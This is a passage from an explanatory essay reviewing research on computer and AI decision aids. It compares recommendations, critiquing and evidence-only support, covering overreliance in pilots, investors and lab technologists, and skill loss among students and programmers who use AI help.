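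*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and help crews change them. Drawing on both groups, Smith et al. conclude that an early suggestion from the computer can influence how people assess a situation and evaluate the alternatives. If the computer's brittleness makes that suggestion poor, it can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

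### Reversing the roles in the blood laboratory

In flight planning, the person checked the machine's solution. Two studies of hospital laboratories examined critiquing, which reverses these roles.

Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to find out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because some would attack the donated cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose surface markers are known, and infers the antibodies from the pattern of reactions. If the serum doesn't react with cells that carry a certain marker, for instance, the patient probably has no antibody against that marker. But there are exceptions, and a patient may have several antibodies at once, so the technologist can easily rule out an antibody that is present.

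In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (published online in 2020), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues report a pilot study of 32 certified technologists that compared two roles for the computer. In one, the computer automatically completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In the other, the technologist did the analysis and the computer criticised it along the way. The version that completed subtasks led to 29 percent more errors than the critiquing version.

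This suggests that partial automation can cause difficulty even when the user asks for it and still makes the final diagnosis. If the computer crosses out ten possible antibodies at once, the technologist sees a shorter list and may never consider whether one of the ten belongs on it. If she had crossed them out herself, she would have looked at the evidence for each. But this was a small preliminary study, and the comparison doesn't show whether either version was better than no computer.

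*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared two groups of technologists solving the same four cases, one with a critiquing program and the other without decision support. The group with the program had a lower rate of misdiagnosis. If the program had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance fewer than five times in a million.

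The AIDA result is much stronger statistically than anything in Case 3, but it shows only that a good critic can improve on unaided work. No group received a complete solution from the same program, so the study did not test whether critiquing is better than providing one.

Critiquing does not remove the need for a filter either. A critic flags a share *h* of the person's errors and, by mistake, a share *f* of his correct steps, so he still has to decide which comments to believe. But he has an advantage over the pilot with the orange route because he has already examined the case and has his own reasons to compare with the comment. When a brittle critic misses something, he is left with his own analysis, which may be wrong, but the machine did not lead him to it.

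### Timing or the finished route

The flight-planning and laboratory studies both seem to suggest that people should think before the machine answers. Smith et al. emphasise this by warning about suggestions that come early in a person's own evaluation. The advice is sensible, but the experiments support it only indirectly.

The automatic version gave its route before the pilot had done anything, while the middle version waited for him to ask. This difference in timing does not seem to have been decisive. Four pilots in one group and three in the other chose the poor route, and in Case 1 both groups accepted the computer's route nine times out of ten. There was a larger difference between pilots who could get a complete route from the computer and pilots who had to build one.

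One possible reason is that pilots with the middle version often asked for a route after only a brief look at the weather, so they too got the suggestion early. Another is that a finished route, no matter when it arrives, changes how a person examines the problem, because he can check the total fuel and arrival time without ever studying the individual legs. The laboratory pilot study cannot separate these explanations, because the critic differed from the automatic help both in who did the work and in when the computer contributed.

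In a direct test, every pilot would get the same suggestions from the same program. Half the pilots would see them at the start, and half only after sketching their own route. If the second group rejected bad suggestions more often but good ones no more often, that would be evidence that the delay had improved their sensitivity. If they rejected good and bad suggestions alike more often, they would only have shifted their criterion, perhaps because they had become attached to their own plans.

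### Reading a solution as evidence

Case 3 helps explain Woods's conclusion that people should use a machine's output as evidence. The program correctly solved a narrower problem by finding the shortest route that avoided turbulence and rain, assuming the forecast was exactly right. A pilot who took this eastern route as evidence would know that such a path existed on the forecast map, but would still have to decide how much to trust the map.

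One pilot with the middle version came close to doing this. He asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, and the computer gave him the eastern one, which he treated as one candidate among several. He checked it, sketched a western alternative, and tried to find out what was causing the turbulence there. After studying the weather trends for a long time, he chose the western route but said he might change it later if the storms developed differently.

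Layton and colleagues did not tell any group to treat the suggestions in this way, so they did not test Woods's conclusion directly. But their results suggest that a general instruction to "treat the output as evidence" would not be enough. The pilots who rejected the western route for its turbulence were already weighing evidence. They had a number for the turbulence but none for the chance that two storms would grow together, and they gave that chance no weight.

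Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They acknowledge that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor. They also propose that the program alert the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing problem, or withhold such routes. Designers would have to set that distance. If it were very wide, the alert would sound for almost every summer route across Texas, and crews would learn as little from it as from the detector that was quick to sound.

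## Whether support during reasoning works better than a recommendation

Layton and colleagues showed that pilots work differently when a computer gives them a complete route, but their groups were too small to settle whether this leads to worse choices. Researchers have since run similar comparisons with newer systems, including large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

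These experiments measure up to four outcomes: the quality of the final decisions, overreliance, the time and effort people spend, and which kind of help they prefer. An assistant can improve some of these and worsen others. For example, people may prefer an assistant that saves them ten minutes even if it leaves them with a worse plan.

### Two investment assistants

Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people to invest for an imaginary client, a cautious 40-year-old who planned to invest for about ten years. They could choose from 31 exchange-traded funds, each of which holds many companies' shares and trades like a single share. The goal was to spread the money widely to limit losses from trouble in one country or industry. Eighteen of the participants had bought such funds before.

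Participants built a portfolio without help, then revised it twice, using a different assistant each time. Both ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell when the participant pressed a button. ExtendAI inserted comments into a plan that the participant had already written, with reasons. For instance, when one participant planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds, ExtendAI inserted a question about why they would not buy both, since the funds had different focuses. ExtendAI is thus a critiquing system, and the researchers instructed it not to recommend particular funds.

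| Measure | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Countries added to the portfolio (average) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Reduction in imbalance across countries (average) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Reduction in imbalance across industries (average) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Time on the task (average) | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Confident in the decision before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
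| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better portfolios, but the differences are small, and they ran no significance tests because the study was exploratory. The largest difference, in balance across countries, is about 0.3 standard deviations, and portfolios made with RecommendAI were slightly better balanced across industries. With 21 participants, chance could easily explain differences of this size. The assistants also differed both in when they gave help and in how specific it was, so it would be unclear which of these mattered even if the gap were large.

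The drop from confidence to satisfaction with RecommendAI is more striking, and the researchers suggest it may be a form of overreliance. But satisfaction also depended on how each portfolio performed in a market with invented prices.

People who disliked RecommendAI felt that it left them out of the decision, and some could not tell what its suggestions were based on. One admitted to following it without much thought. Participants complained that ExtendAI's comments were too general to act on and contained few new ideas, and that writing out a whole plan was tedious. Some also struggled to put vague intentions into words.

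ExtendAI seemed most useful to people whose plans were still half formed. Those who had worked out a detailed plan tended to defend it, and one later conceded that comments dismissed as noise might not have been. Asking people for a plan first therefore risks making them reject good advice as well as bad.

### End-to-end solutions and process-oriented support

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) places this experiment in a wider contrast between end-to-end solutions and process-oriented support. An end-to-end solution is a complete answer that the machine produces directly from the data, for the user to accept, reject or edit. Process-oriented support helps people incrementally with the steps of a decision, focusing on what they find hardest about it. Zhang and Reicherts argue that people given a solution reason backward from the answer to facts that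 might support it, while people given help with the steps reason forward from the facts. This contrast is close to Woods's and includes his demand that designers look for the weak point first.

*Machine as Prosthesis or Machine as Instrument* bases its case against end-to-end solutions on earlier studies by the same authors. In one, people over-relied on recommendations more often the longer they used the system, even when the sessions were short and spread out over time. In two others, people could usually judge a recommendation when the decision was easy but accepted far too many when it was hard. Someone who does not understand the problem has little basis for disagreeing with the machine. This over-reliance is a serious drawback because people most want help with hard decisions.

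Process-oriented support takes a different form in each task. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a system by Lindvall and colleagues for pathologists, who have difficulty finding small tumours in huge images. The system shows the pathologist suspicious regions but not its estimate of how likely each one is to be cancer. Its designers set it to flag too many regions rather than too few, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in any of them can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. For investors, who may act too emotionally when markets move, Reicherts and colleagues built a chatbot that asked questions about an intended trade. It led investors to consider points they had neglected, though its scripted questions sometimes had little to do with what they were thinking.

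### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller (not the physician who built ATTENDING) made a more specific proposal in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Explainable programs usually give an answer and then the reasons for it, a pattern he calls "recommend and defend." He proposes "evaluative AI," in which a program gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering, without recommending one.

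If the pilot over Oregon asked such a program about the southern route, it might show that the route would stay clear of the storm even if the storm drifted, but would have headwinds and use more fuel. It would also give the advantages and drawbacks of the northern route, without ranking the two. A recommendation with an explanation would mostly cover the reasons for choosing north, which is little help if he wants to know what is good about south.

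One way to generate such evidence is to calculate its weight. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the weight is:

weight = log [ P(*e* given *h*) / P(*e* given not *h*) ]

Suppose that a wind pattern comes before 40 percent of the storms that drift south and 10 percent of those that do not. The ratio is 4, so its logarithm, the weight of the evidence, is positive, and the pattern supports the hypothesis that this storm will drift south. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be negative and the pattern would count against the hypothesis. When pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up, so a program can show how much each one contributes. The program could also use the total to choose a hypothesis, but in Miller's scheme the person makes that judgement.

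Other writers have reached similar conclusions by argument. Koon (2025) argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that tools for reasoning should be "pre-conclusive", so that people use them while reaching their own conclusions. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) object in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that most medical "decision support" gives doctors ready-made conclusions.

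Miller grants that recommendations may work best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It therefore suggests evaluative AI for experts who face serious decisions and have time to explore them.

### Decision quality

Tests of whether Miller's proposal improves decisions have had mixed results. The most favourable result comes from Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), who used weights of evidence in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants decided more accurately when given evidence for and against each hypothesis than when given a recommendation or only an explanation.

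*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, found no significant improvement. Its program showed the evidence for and against an option only when participants asked for it, and they made little use of this feature. Unlike a recommendation, which even an inattentive user sees, this kind of aid can help only people who choose to look at it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found no difference in accuracy among 290 participants from the general public. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were false leads. One group had no help. A second group received only a recommendation, a third also received an explanation, and a fourth received a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. The AI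 was right 70 percent of the time. Tim Miller also co-authored the favourable study by Le and colleagues.

Benk and Miller then looked at the kinds of mistakes people made. They used signal detection theory, with a theme's presence as the signal, and calculated the criterion as:

*c* = −½ [ z(*H*) + z(*F*) ]

Here *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, and *F* is the share of absent themes they accept. A higher *c* means someone wants more evidence before saying yes, and a *c* of zero means they lean neither way. Unaided participants had a *c* of about 1.16. Compared with that level, *c* was 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. For people who saw evidence but no recommendation, *c* did not differ significantly from the unaided level.

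For someone with a *d′* of 1, for example, lowering *c* by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes accepted from about 25 to 37 percent and the share of absent themes accepted from about 5 to 9 percent. If the task were matching suspects to evidence, this shift would produce more correct identifications and more false accusations.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because average accuracy does not show it. Whether it does harm depends on the task. The unaided participants were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved people closer to a neutral criterion. That would be an improvement wherever missing a real theme is as bad as accepting a false one.

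In studies so far, giving people evidence instead of a recommendation has sometimes improved their decisions and sometimes made no difference. The null results come from short tasks that required little specialist knowledge, so they are weak evidence of what would happen with physicians or pilots, who may have knowledge that the machine lacks.

### A display for negotiating rent

A display can help when people have too much to keep track of. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people acted as tenants and negotiated with a language model acting as the landlord. They negotiated over one, three, five or seven issues at a time, such as which utilities the rent would include. Each issue had seven options, and neither side knew how much the other valued each option.

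Without help, the tenants did about as well with three issues as with one, but their results fell by about one standard deviation at five and again at seven. With a display, results did not fall significantly.

The display showed a grid of issues and options, shaded green where agreement looked possible. The program first treated all seven options on an issue as equally likely to suit the landlord, then updated these estimates after each offer. If the landlord first proposed option 4, for example, the basic rule would raise the estimate for that option from 14 to 40 percent and for its two neighbours to 20 percent each, and lower the rest to 5 percent each. The program then adjusted for the range and consistency of the landlord's offers. A separate bar showed how close the whole negotiation was to agreement and which side it favoured.

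Parmar and Silpasuwanchai call their tool a "cognitive prosthesis", meaning an extension of the user's mind that leaves strategy to the user. This is Bradshaw's broad sense of the word, and in Woods's tradition the tool would be an instrument. But it comes close to giving advice, because it reserves the brightest green for options that are good for the tenant and likely to satisfy the landlord. A tenant could therefore treat the shading as a list of recommended offers.

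The experiment did not compare the display with a recommendation. Everyone negotiated without the display first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The eight negotiations covered 32 issues drawn from a set of only 16, so participants met some issues more than once. The article also has inconsistencies. It reports in one place that the display shortened the conversations and in another that it lengthened them, and it gives identical test statistics for confidence and time pressure. The result supports the idea of relieving people's memory, but another group should repeat the experiment with the order reversed for half of the participants.

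### Overreliance

Zhang, Feger and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of overreliance. They put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, where each used one of four versions of a tool for choosing where to land in an emergency. All four versions had a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and flying times.

In the most revealing case, the pilots were flying from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg when a power cut closed Hamburg's airport, about an hour before they were due to land. The program recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights to Hamburg also had to divert, and Hanover was running out of room. The program did not consider traffic, and the pilots had been told that it used only what was in the table. The researchers counted a pilot as overreliant if he chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

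| Version | Help before the emergency | Help during the emergency | Overreliant pilots (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Table only | 1 |
| Recommendations | None | Table with problems highlighted and up to three airports recommended | 6 |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 |
| Both | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights and recommendations | 3 |

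The difference between the recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant. The other two versions did not differ significantly from the baseline, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the groups were small.

Zhang and Reicherts later summarised this experiment as showing that continuous support led to less overreliance than recommendations. The differences are in that direction, but the numbers are too small to establish it. If the two versions had the same effect, an exact test gives about a 60 percent chance of a gap at least as large as four against six, and about a 30 percent chance of one at least as large as three against six.

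The four overreliant pilots with continuous support also show that a display can mislead without recommending anything. Some of the airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the program marked in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the red highlights found them hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe. One said they looked at Hanover because of the red. The designers meant the highlights as hints, but for some pilots they worked as advice against Berlin.

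Other research confirms that wrong recommendations sway people. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that people who saw a wrong suggestion from an AI made the wrong decision significantly more often than people who saw none. Tutors who saw only the wrong suggestion made the wrong decision in 66 percent of cases, and participants recruited online did so in 76 percent.

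It is less certain whether evidence without a recommendation avoids the problem. Le and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on the AI but slightly increased under-reliance, which means rejecting the machine when it is right. An aid can therefore reduce overreliance without improving decisions. Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. People using one aid follow the machine on 20 of its 30 wrong answers and reject seven of its right ones, so they get 73 right. People using a second aid follow it on only 14 of the wrong answers but reject 13 of the right ones, so they also get 73 right. The second aid prevents six mistakes and adds six others, so it is better only if the ones it prevents are more serious.

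Some common measures cannot detect this trade-off. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that many of them count how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer, without considering whether the AI was right. In the investment study, for example, 45 percent of the trades that people made with RecommendAI were ones it had suggested, while 23 percent of their trades with ExtendAI were not in their original plans. These figures roughly indicate how much each assistant influenced people, but not whether people were right to be influenced.

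### Time and effort

Recommendations usually save time. In the investment study, people took about twice as long with ExtendAI, and they spent nearly half of that time writing out their plans. They also rated the work as somewhat more demanding. In the word puzzles, people averaged 48.5 seconds with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. Accuracy was about the same, so the recommendation was more efficient for that task. An exception is the study by Le and colleagues, in which participants decided better without taking longer, according to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*.

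The pilots were another exception. When an engine failed on a flight from Geneva to London, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with the plain table. The three versions did not differ significantly, so a recommendation saved no clear amount of time over the highlights, probably because pilots stopped to check it.

The version with both kinds of help did best when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots using it decided 82 seconds faster than those given only recommendations, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.073). Many had used the display earlier in the flight to pick Casablanca as the place to go in an urgent emergency, so the program's recommendation of Casablanca confirmed the plan they already had. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had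 to start checking it when it appeared.

This comparison excludes the attention pilots gave the display before the emergency, because timing started when they turned to the tool after the emergency began. For an airline, that earlier effort may be worthwhile, since a minute in cruise usually matters less than a minute during an emergency. The benefit also depends on the pilot preparing for the right emergency. When Hamburg closed, most pilots had been preparing to land somewhere quickly, but they now needed an airport near Hamburg and were in no hurry. In that case, the versions took about equally long.

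### What users prefer

Neither form of help was a clear favourite, with eleven of the investors preferring RecommendAI and ten preferring ExtendAI. More of them said they would use an assistant like RecommendAI in real life (86 percent against 76), but more found ExtendAI helpful (81 percent against 71). Reicherts and colleagues note that in earlier studies, online workers doing simple tasks preferred systems that required less effort. They suggest that more realistic tasks reveal a second group of users, who want to stay involved in the decision.

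Preferences are also a poor guide to which help works better. Two thirds of the investors felt RecommendAI gave them new insights, compared with about half for ExtendAI, yet their portfolios were if anything slightly better with ExtendAI. People can easily overlook how an assistant improved their plan, because the plan still feels like their own work.

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights, at least in principle. But each pilot had used only one version, so many were judging a form of help they had not tried.

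The pilots agreed most strongly about the table. Thirty of the 32 valued having all the information in one place, which today they have to collect from several sources. Even the version without AI provided this. Their main question about the program, raised by 17, was exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time to an airport included the approach. A pilot needs to know this to use the figure in his own reasoning, whether or not the program recommends an airport.

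Several pilots suggested that the program should show its recommendation only after they had made up their own minds. One compared this to good practice between a captain and a first officer. A captain who wants a real second opinion has to let the first officer choose an airport before naming one, because a first officer who is asked whether they object to the captain's choice will probably agree.

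## What people can do once the aid is removed

A first officer who has to name an airport before hearing the captain's choice also practices choosing airports. If a program always recommends an airport first, both pilots may get less practice. Woods raised the general problem in 1985. If filtering a machine's solutions takes expertise, he asked, what determines whether its users can develop or keep that expertise?

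### The loss-of-skill argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already worked through a similar problem for the operators of automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks he cannot think how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

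| Step | Type of claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting bad solutions takes expertise | Empirical | Beginners can recognise bad solutions too |
| People gain and keep expertise through practice | Empirical | Study without practice works as well |
| An aid that solves the problem removes the practice | Partly true by definition, partly empirical | Users still work out their own answers, or practise elsewhere |
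| People who rely on the aid become worse at rejecting its bad solutions | Follows from the other three | – |

Woods wrote only that expertise "would seem to be required". The experienced pilots who accepted a poor route across Texas show that it may not be enough, but it could still be necessary.

Bainbridge notes that experienced operators can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot the target in both directions. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the plant like a beginner. He will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

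She expected the same of diagnosis and planning. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. She thought operators who had only studied the theory in a classroom would understand little of it and soon forget it.

Even a fully skilled operator lacks a current picture of the process when he suddenly has to take over from a machine. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

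Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. An aid could therefore seem safe for years because its first users had learned the job without it. Most of the experiments described so far tested pilots and physicians who had trained without an aid. They show how well those people can check an aid's answers, but the next generation, trained with one, may do worse.

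### A tool that improved decisions but not knowledge

Supporters of instruments could accept this whole argument as a criticism of prostheses. If an aid leaves the reasoning to the person, he should stay in practice, and a good display might even teach him how the problem works.

Canadian defence researchers built IMAGE, a set of tools that seemed well suited to do this. *IMAGE final report* (Lizotte, Bernier and colleagues, 2012) describes its purpose as helping experts from different fields reach a shared understanding of a complex situation more quickly. The tools let people run what-if simulations, see the results graphically and represent what they knew about the situation.

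In *A cognitive prosthesis for complex decision-making*, Tremblay, Gagnon and colleagues (2017) tested IMAGE on the management of a military convoy, comparing desktop and immersive versions with a baseline set of tools. People using IMAGE made better decisions, and the immersive version gave no extra benefit. But once the researchers took IMAGE away, its users had no better structural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the parts of a problem affect each other. For a convoy, this might include how the choice of road affects both speed and exposure to attack.

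Despite the paper's title, IMAGE was an instrument in Woods's sense, because it helped people explore the problem and left the decision to them. The result therefore casts doubt on the claim that instruments build understanding. A person can use a simulation to find the faster road without learning why it is faster, and may have to run the simulation again for the next convoy.

In 1983, Bainbridge asked how much an operator would learn about a plant from a display so clear that he could take it in without thinking. Research on memory had suggested that people remember information better when they have thought harder about its meaning. She noted that it would be ironic if the display that best matched the operator's thinking was not the best one to give him.

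IMAGE's users made better decisions while they had the tool, which is what Woods's test of a joint system requires, but they showed no gain in structural knowledge. So an instrument can pass that test without its user learning anything that lasts. The result is not evidence that the tool made anyone less knowledgeable, and a single experiment can miss a small gain.

Research on generative AI cited in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) has found similar results. Wu and colleagues studied everyday writing tasks, such as drafting a welcoming email. People wrote better with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks that they did alone. Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants without technical training and called it an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new abilities in data science disappeared when they lost access to it.

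### Answers and hints for students

Tutoring allows a more direct comparison between the two conceptions, because a program can give students either the answer or hints towards it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on high school students practising mathematics with OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as randomised evidence that AI help during practice can make students worse at working alone later. The tutor that gave hints removed only part of the harm.

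Liu and colleagues ran randomised experiments with adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 percent on average, compared with 74 percent for the group that had worked alone throughout.

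That gap is probably overstated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying answers. In all, they excluded only six of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the other group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The AI group solved 71 percent of the problems and the other group 77 percent, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. People in the AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10 percent against 7), but chance could explain that difference.

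This is good evidence that having answers available for about ten minutes can leave people slightly worse at the next few problems. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while many in the AI group had practised on very few. Annoyance at losing the help may also explain some of the gap, since nobody earned more for a correct answer. Liu and colleagues caution against applying the results to all tasks.

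How people said they had used the AI was closely related to how they did afterwards:

| Group in the second experiment | Share of the AI group | Problems solved without AI at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| Had no AI | – | 77% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had the AI, as a supporter of the instrument conception would expect. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is not randomised. Those who had the AI but did not use it did better than those who never had it, although both groups had solved the problems by themselves. This suggests that the groups differed in ability or motivation in ways that did not show up on three easy problems.

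*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

Most people used the sidebar to get answers, though some used it as a tutor. A designer who wants users to keep practising therefore cannot assume they will ask for hints just because the tool can give them.

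### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested people closer to Woods's competent user. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years of experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program handle several jobs at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

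The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. AI users finished in about 23 minutes on average and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which matters for the loss-of-skill argument because finding errors is what a solution filter does. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. But the study's preregistered plan did not include the comparison of question types, so it needs repeating.

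The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
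| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The last two groups received finished code and still learned, so receiving a solution may do less harm than failing to think about it afterwards. But these groups included only five people, who chose to ask for explanations and may have been keener to learn from the start.

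Shen and Tamkin had also seen a large gap in quiz scores in a pilot study of 20 people. In earlier pilots on one recruitment platform, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched platforms and checked the screen recordings. Online experiments without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI, because some of the comparison group may be using it too.

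In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts the main finding but disputes some of the conclusions people drew from it. He points out that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and says the rest were 25 percent faster. He also notes that GPT-4o was already dated and that the programmers had no incentive to teach themselves Trio.

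Goedecke's most interesting objection is that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. If AI users learn 75 percent as much per task, they break even when they complete a third more tasks in the same time. The quiz averages happen to have about that ratio, 50 to 67. At 23 minutes per session instead of 25, AI users would complete only about 9 percent more tasks, far too few. At the speed he calculates for those who did not retype, they would come much closer to breaking even. But this calculation assumes that quiz scores measure learning and that every new task teaches as much as the last. A programmer who hands ten similar tasks to an AI may learn little more from all ten than from the first.

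### Skills that people already have

These experiments mostly involve people learning or practising something for an hour or less. Bainbridge's worry about the former expert concerns skill that fades over months or years, which a 15-minute session cannot test.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how colonoscopists, physicians who examine the bowel with a camera, performed without AI after they had begun using it routinely. These physicians are closer to Bainbridge's operators, since they had learned to do the work themselves. However, Liu and colleagues classify the study as correlational. If physicians perform worse without AI after its introduction, their skills may have faded, but their patients or workload may also have changed. A randomised study would assign some physicians to use AI and others to work without it for months, then compare how well both groups perform without it.

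A much larger observational study suggests that the effect may vary between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site enforces no restriction on AI, so the study looks for a pattern of practice associated with the AI era. Users who showed more of this pattern generally improved more slowly, but there was no such link among those who had qualified for either of two elite international competitions. One explanation is that these users practise alongside the AI while others let it do the practice for them. Or the competitions may select people who learn quickly whatever tools they use.

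*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such questions are hard to settle. Controlled experiments often find that AI improves people's immediate work while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, but these experiments are small. Records of AI use at work cover far more people, but show what they produce rather than what they have learned. The paper therefore does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale.

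The randomised evidence supports the claim that people learn less when a machine does the work. The recent evidence that experts lose skills they already have is thinner, and that claim rests more on Bainbridge's reasoning about memory and practice.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Many people who use calculators can no longer do long division, and few of them suffer for it. Goedecke similarly writes that software engineers are "paid to ship, not to learn". If the aid is always there and almost always right, a test without it measures something users will never have to do.

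This is a good reply for glasses, since it makes no sense to judge them by how well people see after taking them off. But whether it applies to other aids depends on conditions that vary a lot between them.

The aid has to be available whenever someone needs the answer, unless the work can wait. A shopkeeper whose calculator breaks can borrow another. Bainbridge advises shutting a plant down automatically when that is simple and cheap, in which case nobody needs the skill to keep it running. But an aircraft in flight cannot stop while someone repairs its computer. She also warns about displays that fail in an emergency, after operators have come to depend on them. Even 99.9 percent average availability offers little reassurance if most of the failures happen during emergencies.

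The aid's mistakes have to be rare enough, or mild enough, that correcting them would not justify keeping people in practice. Suppose a machine gets 99 percent of cases right and is unavailable in ten of every 10,000. Working alone, a person in practice gets 80 percent right, and a person out of practice gets 50 percent. In the ten cases without the machine, losing the skill means three fewer correct answers. In the others, the machine makes about 100 mistakes. Suppose, optimistically, that a practised person's checking would add a net 40 correct answers, and an unpractised person's none. Losing the skill then means about 43 fewer correct answers in 10,000 cases.

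Keeping the skill could lose more correct answers than it saves. If the person has to do one case in ten alone to stay in practice, he gets 80 percent of those 1,000 cases right instead of the machine's 99 percent, a loss of 190 correct answers. The practice is worth it only if the 43 cases are more than four times as serious as the others. With a machine that is right only 90 percent of the time, the same practice loses about 100 correct answers, and checking at the same rate saves about 360. So the calculator argument becomes stronger as machines improve, as long as their remaining mistakes are not disastrous.

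A person who has lost the skill cannot be responsible for judging the machine's answers. Nobody checks a calculator's long division, but a physician may have to sign a treatment plan that the aid recommends. Bainbridge thought that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept risky ones without a human involved. If that person cannot recognise a mistake, their approval adds little safety. Someone also has to notice when the aid goes out of date, as MYCIN did.

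Even calculators meet the last condition only in part. The navigator with the calculator could safely forget long division, but she still needed to know how to estimate her ship's speed. It is therefore useful to ask which skills people still need to notice an aid's mistakes. These may be fewer than, and different from, the skills needed to do the whole job.

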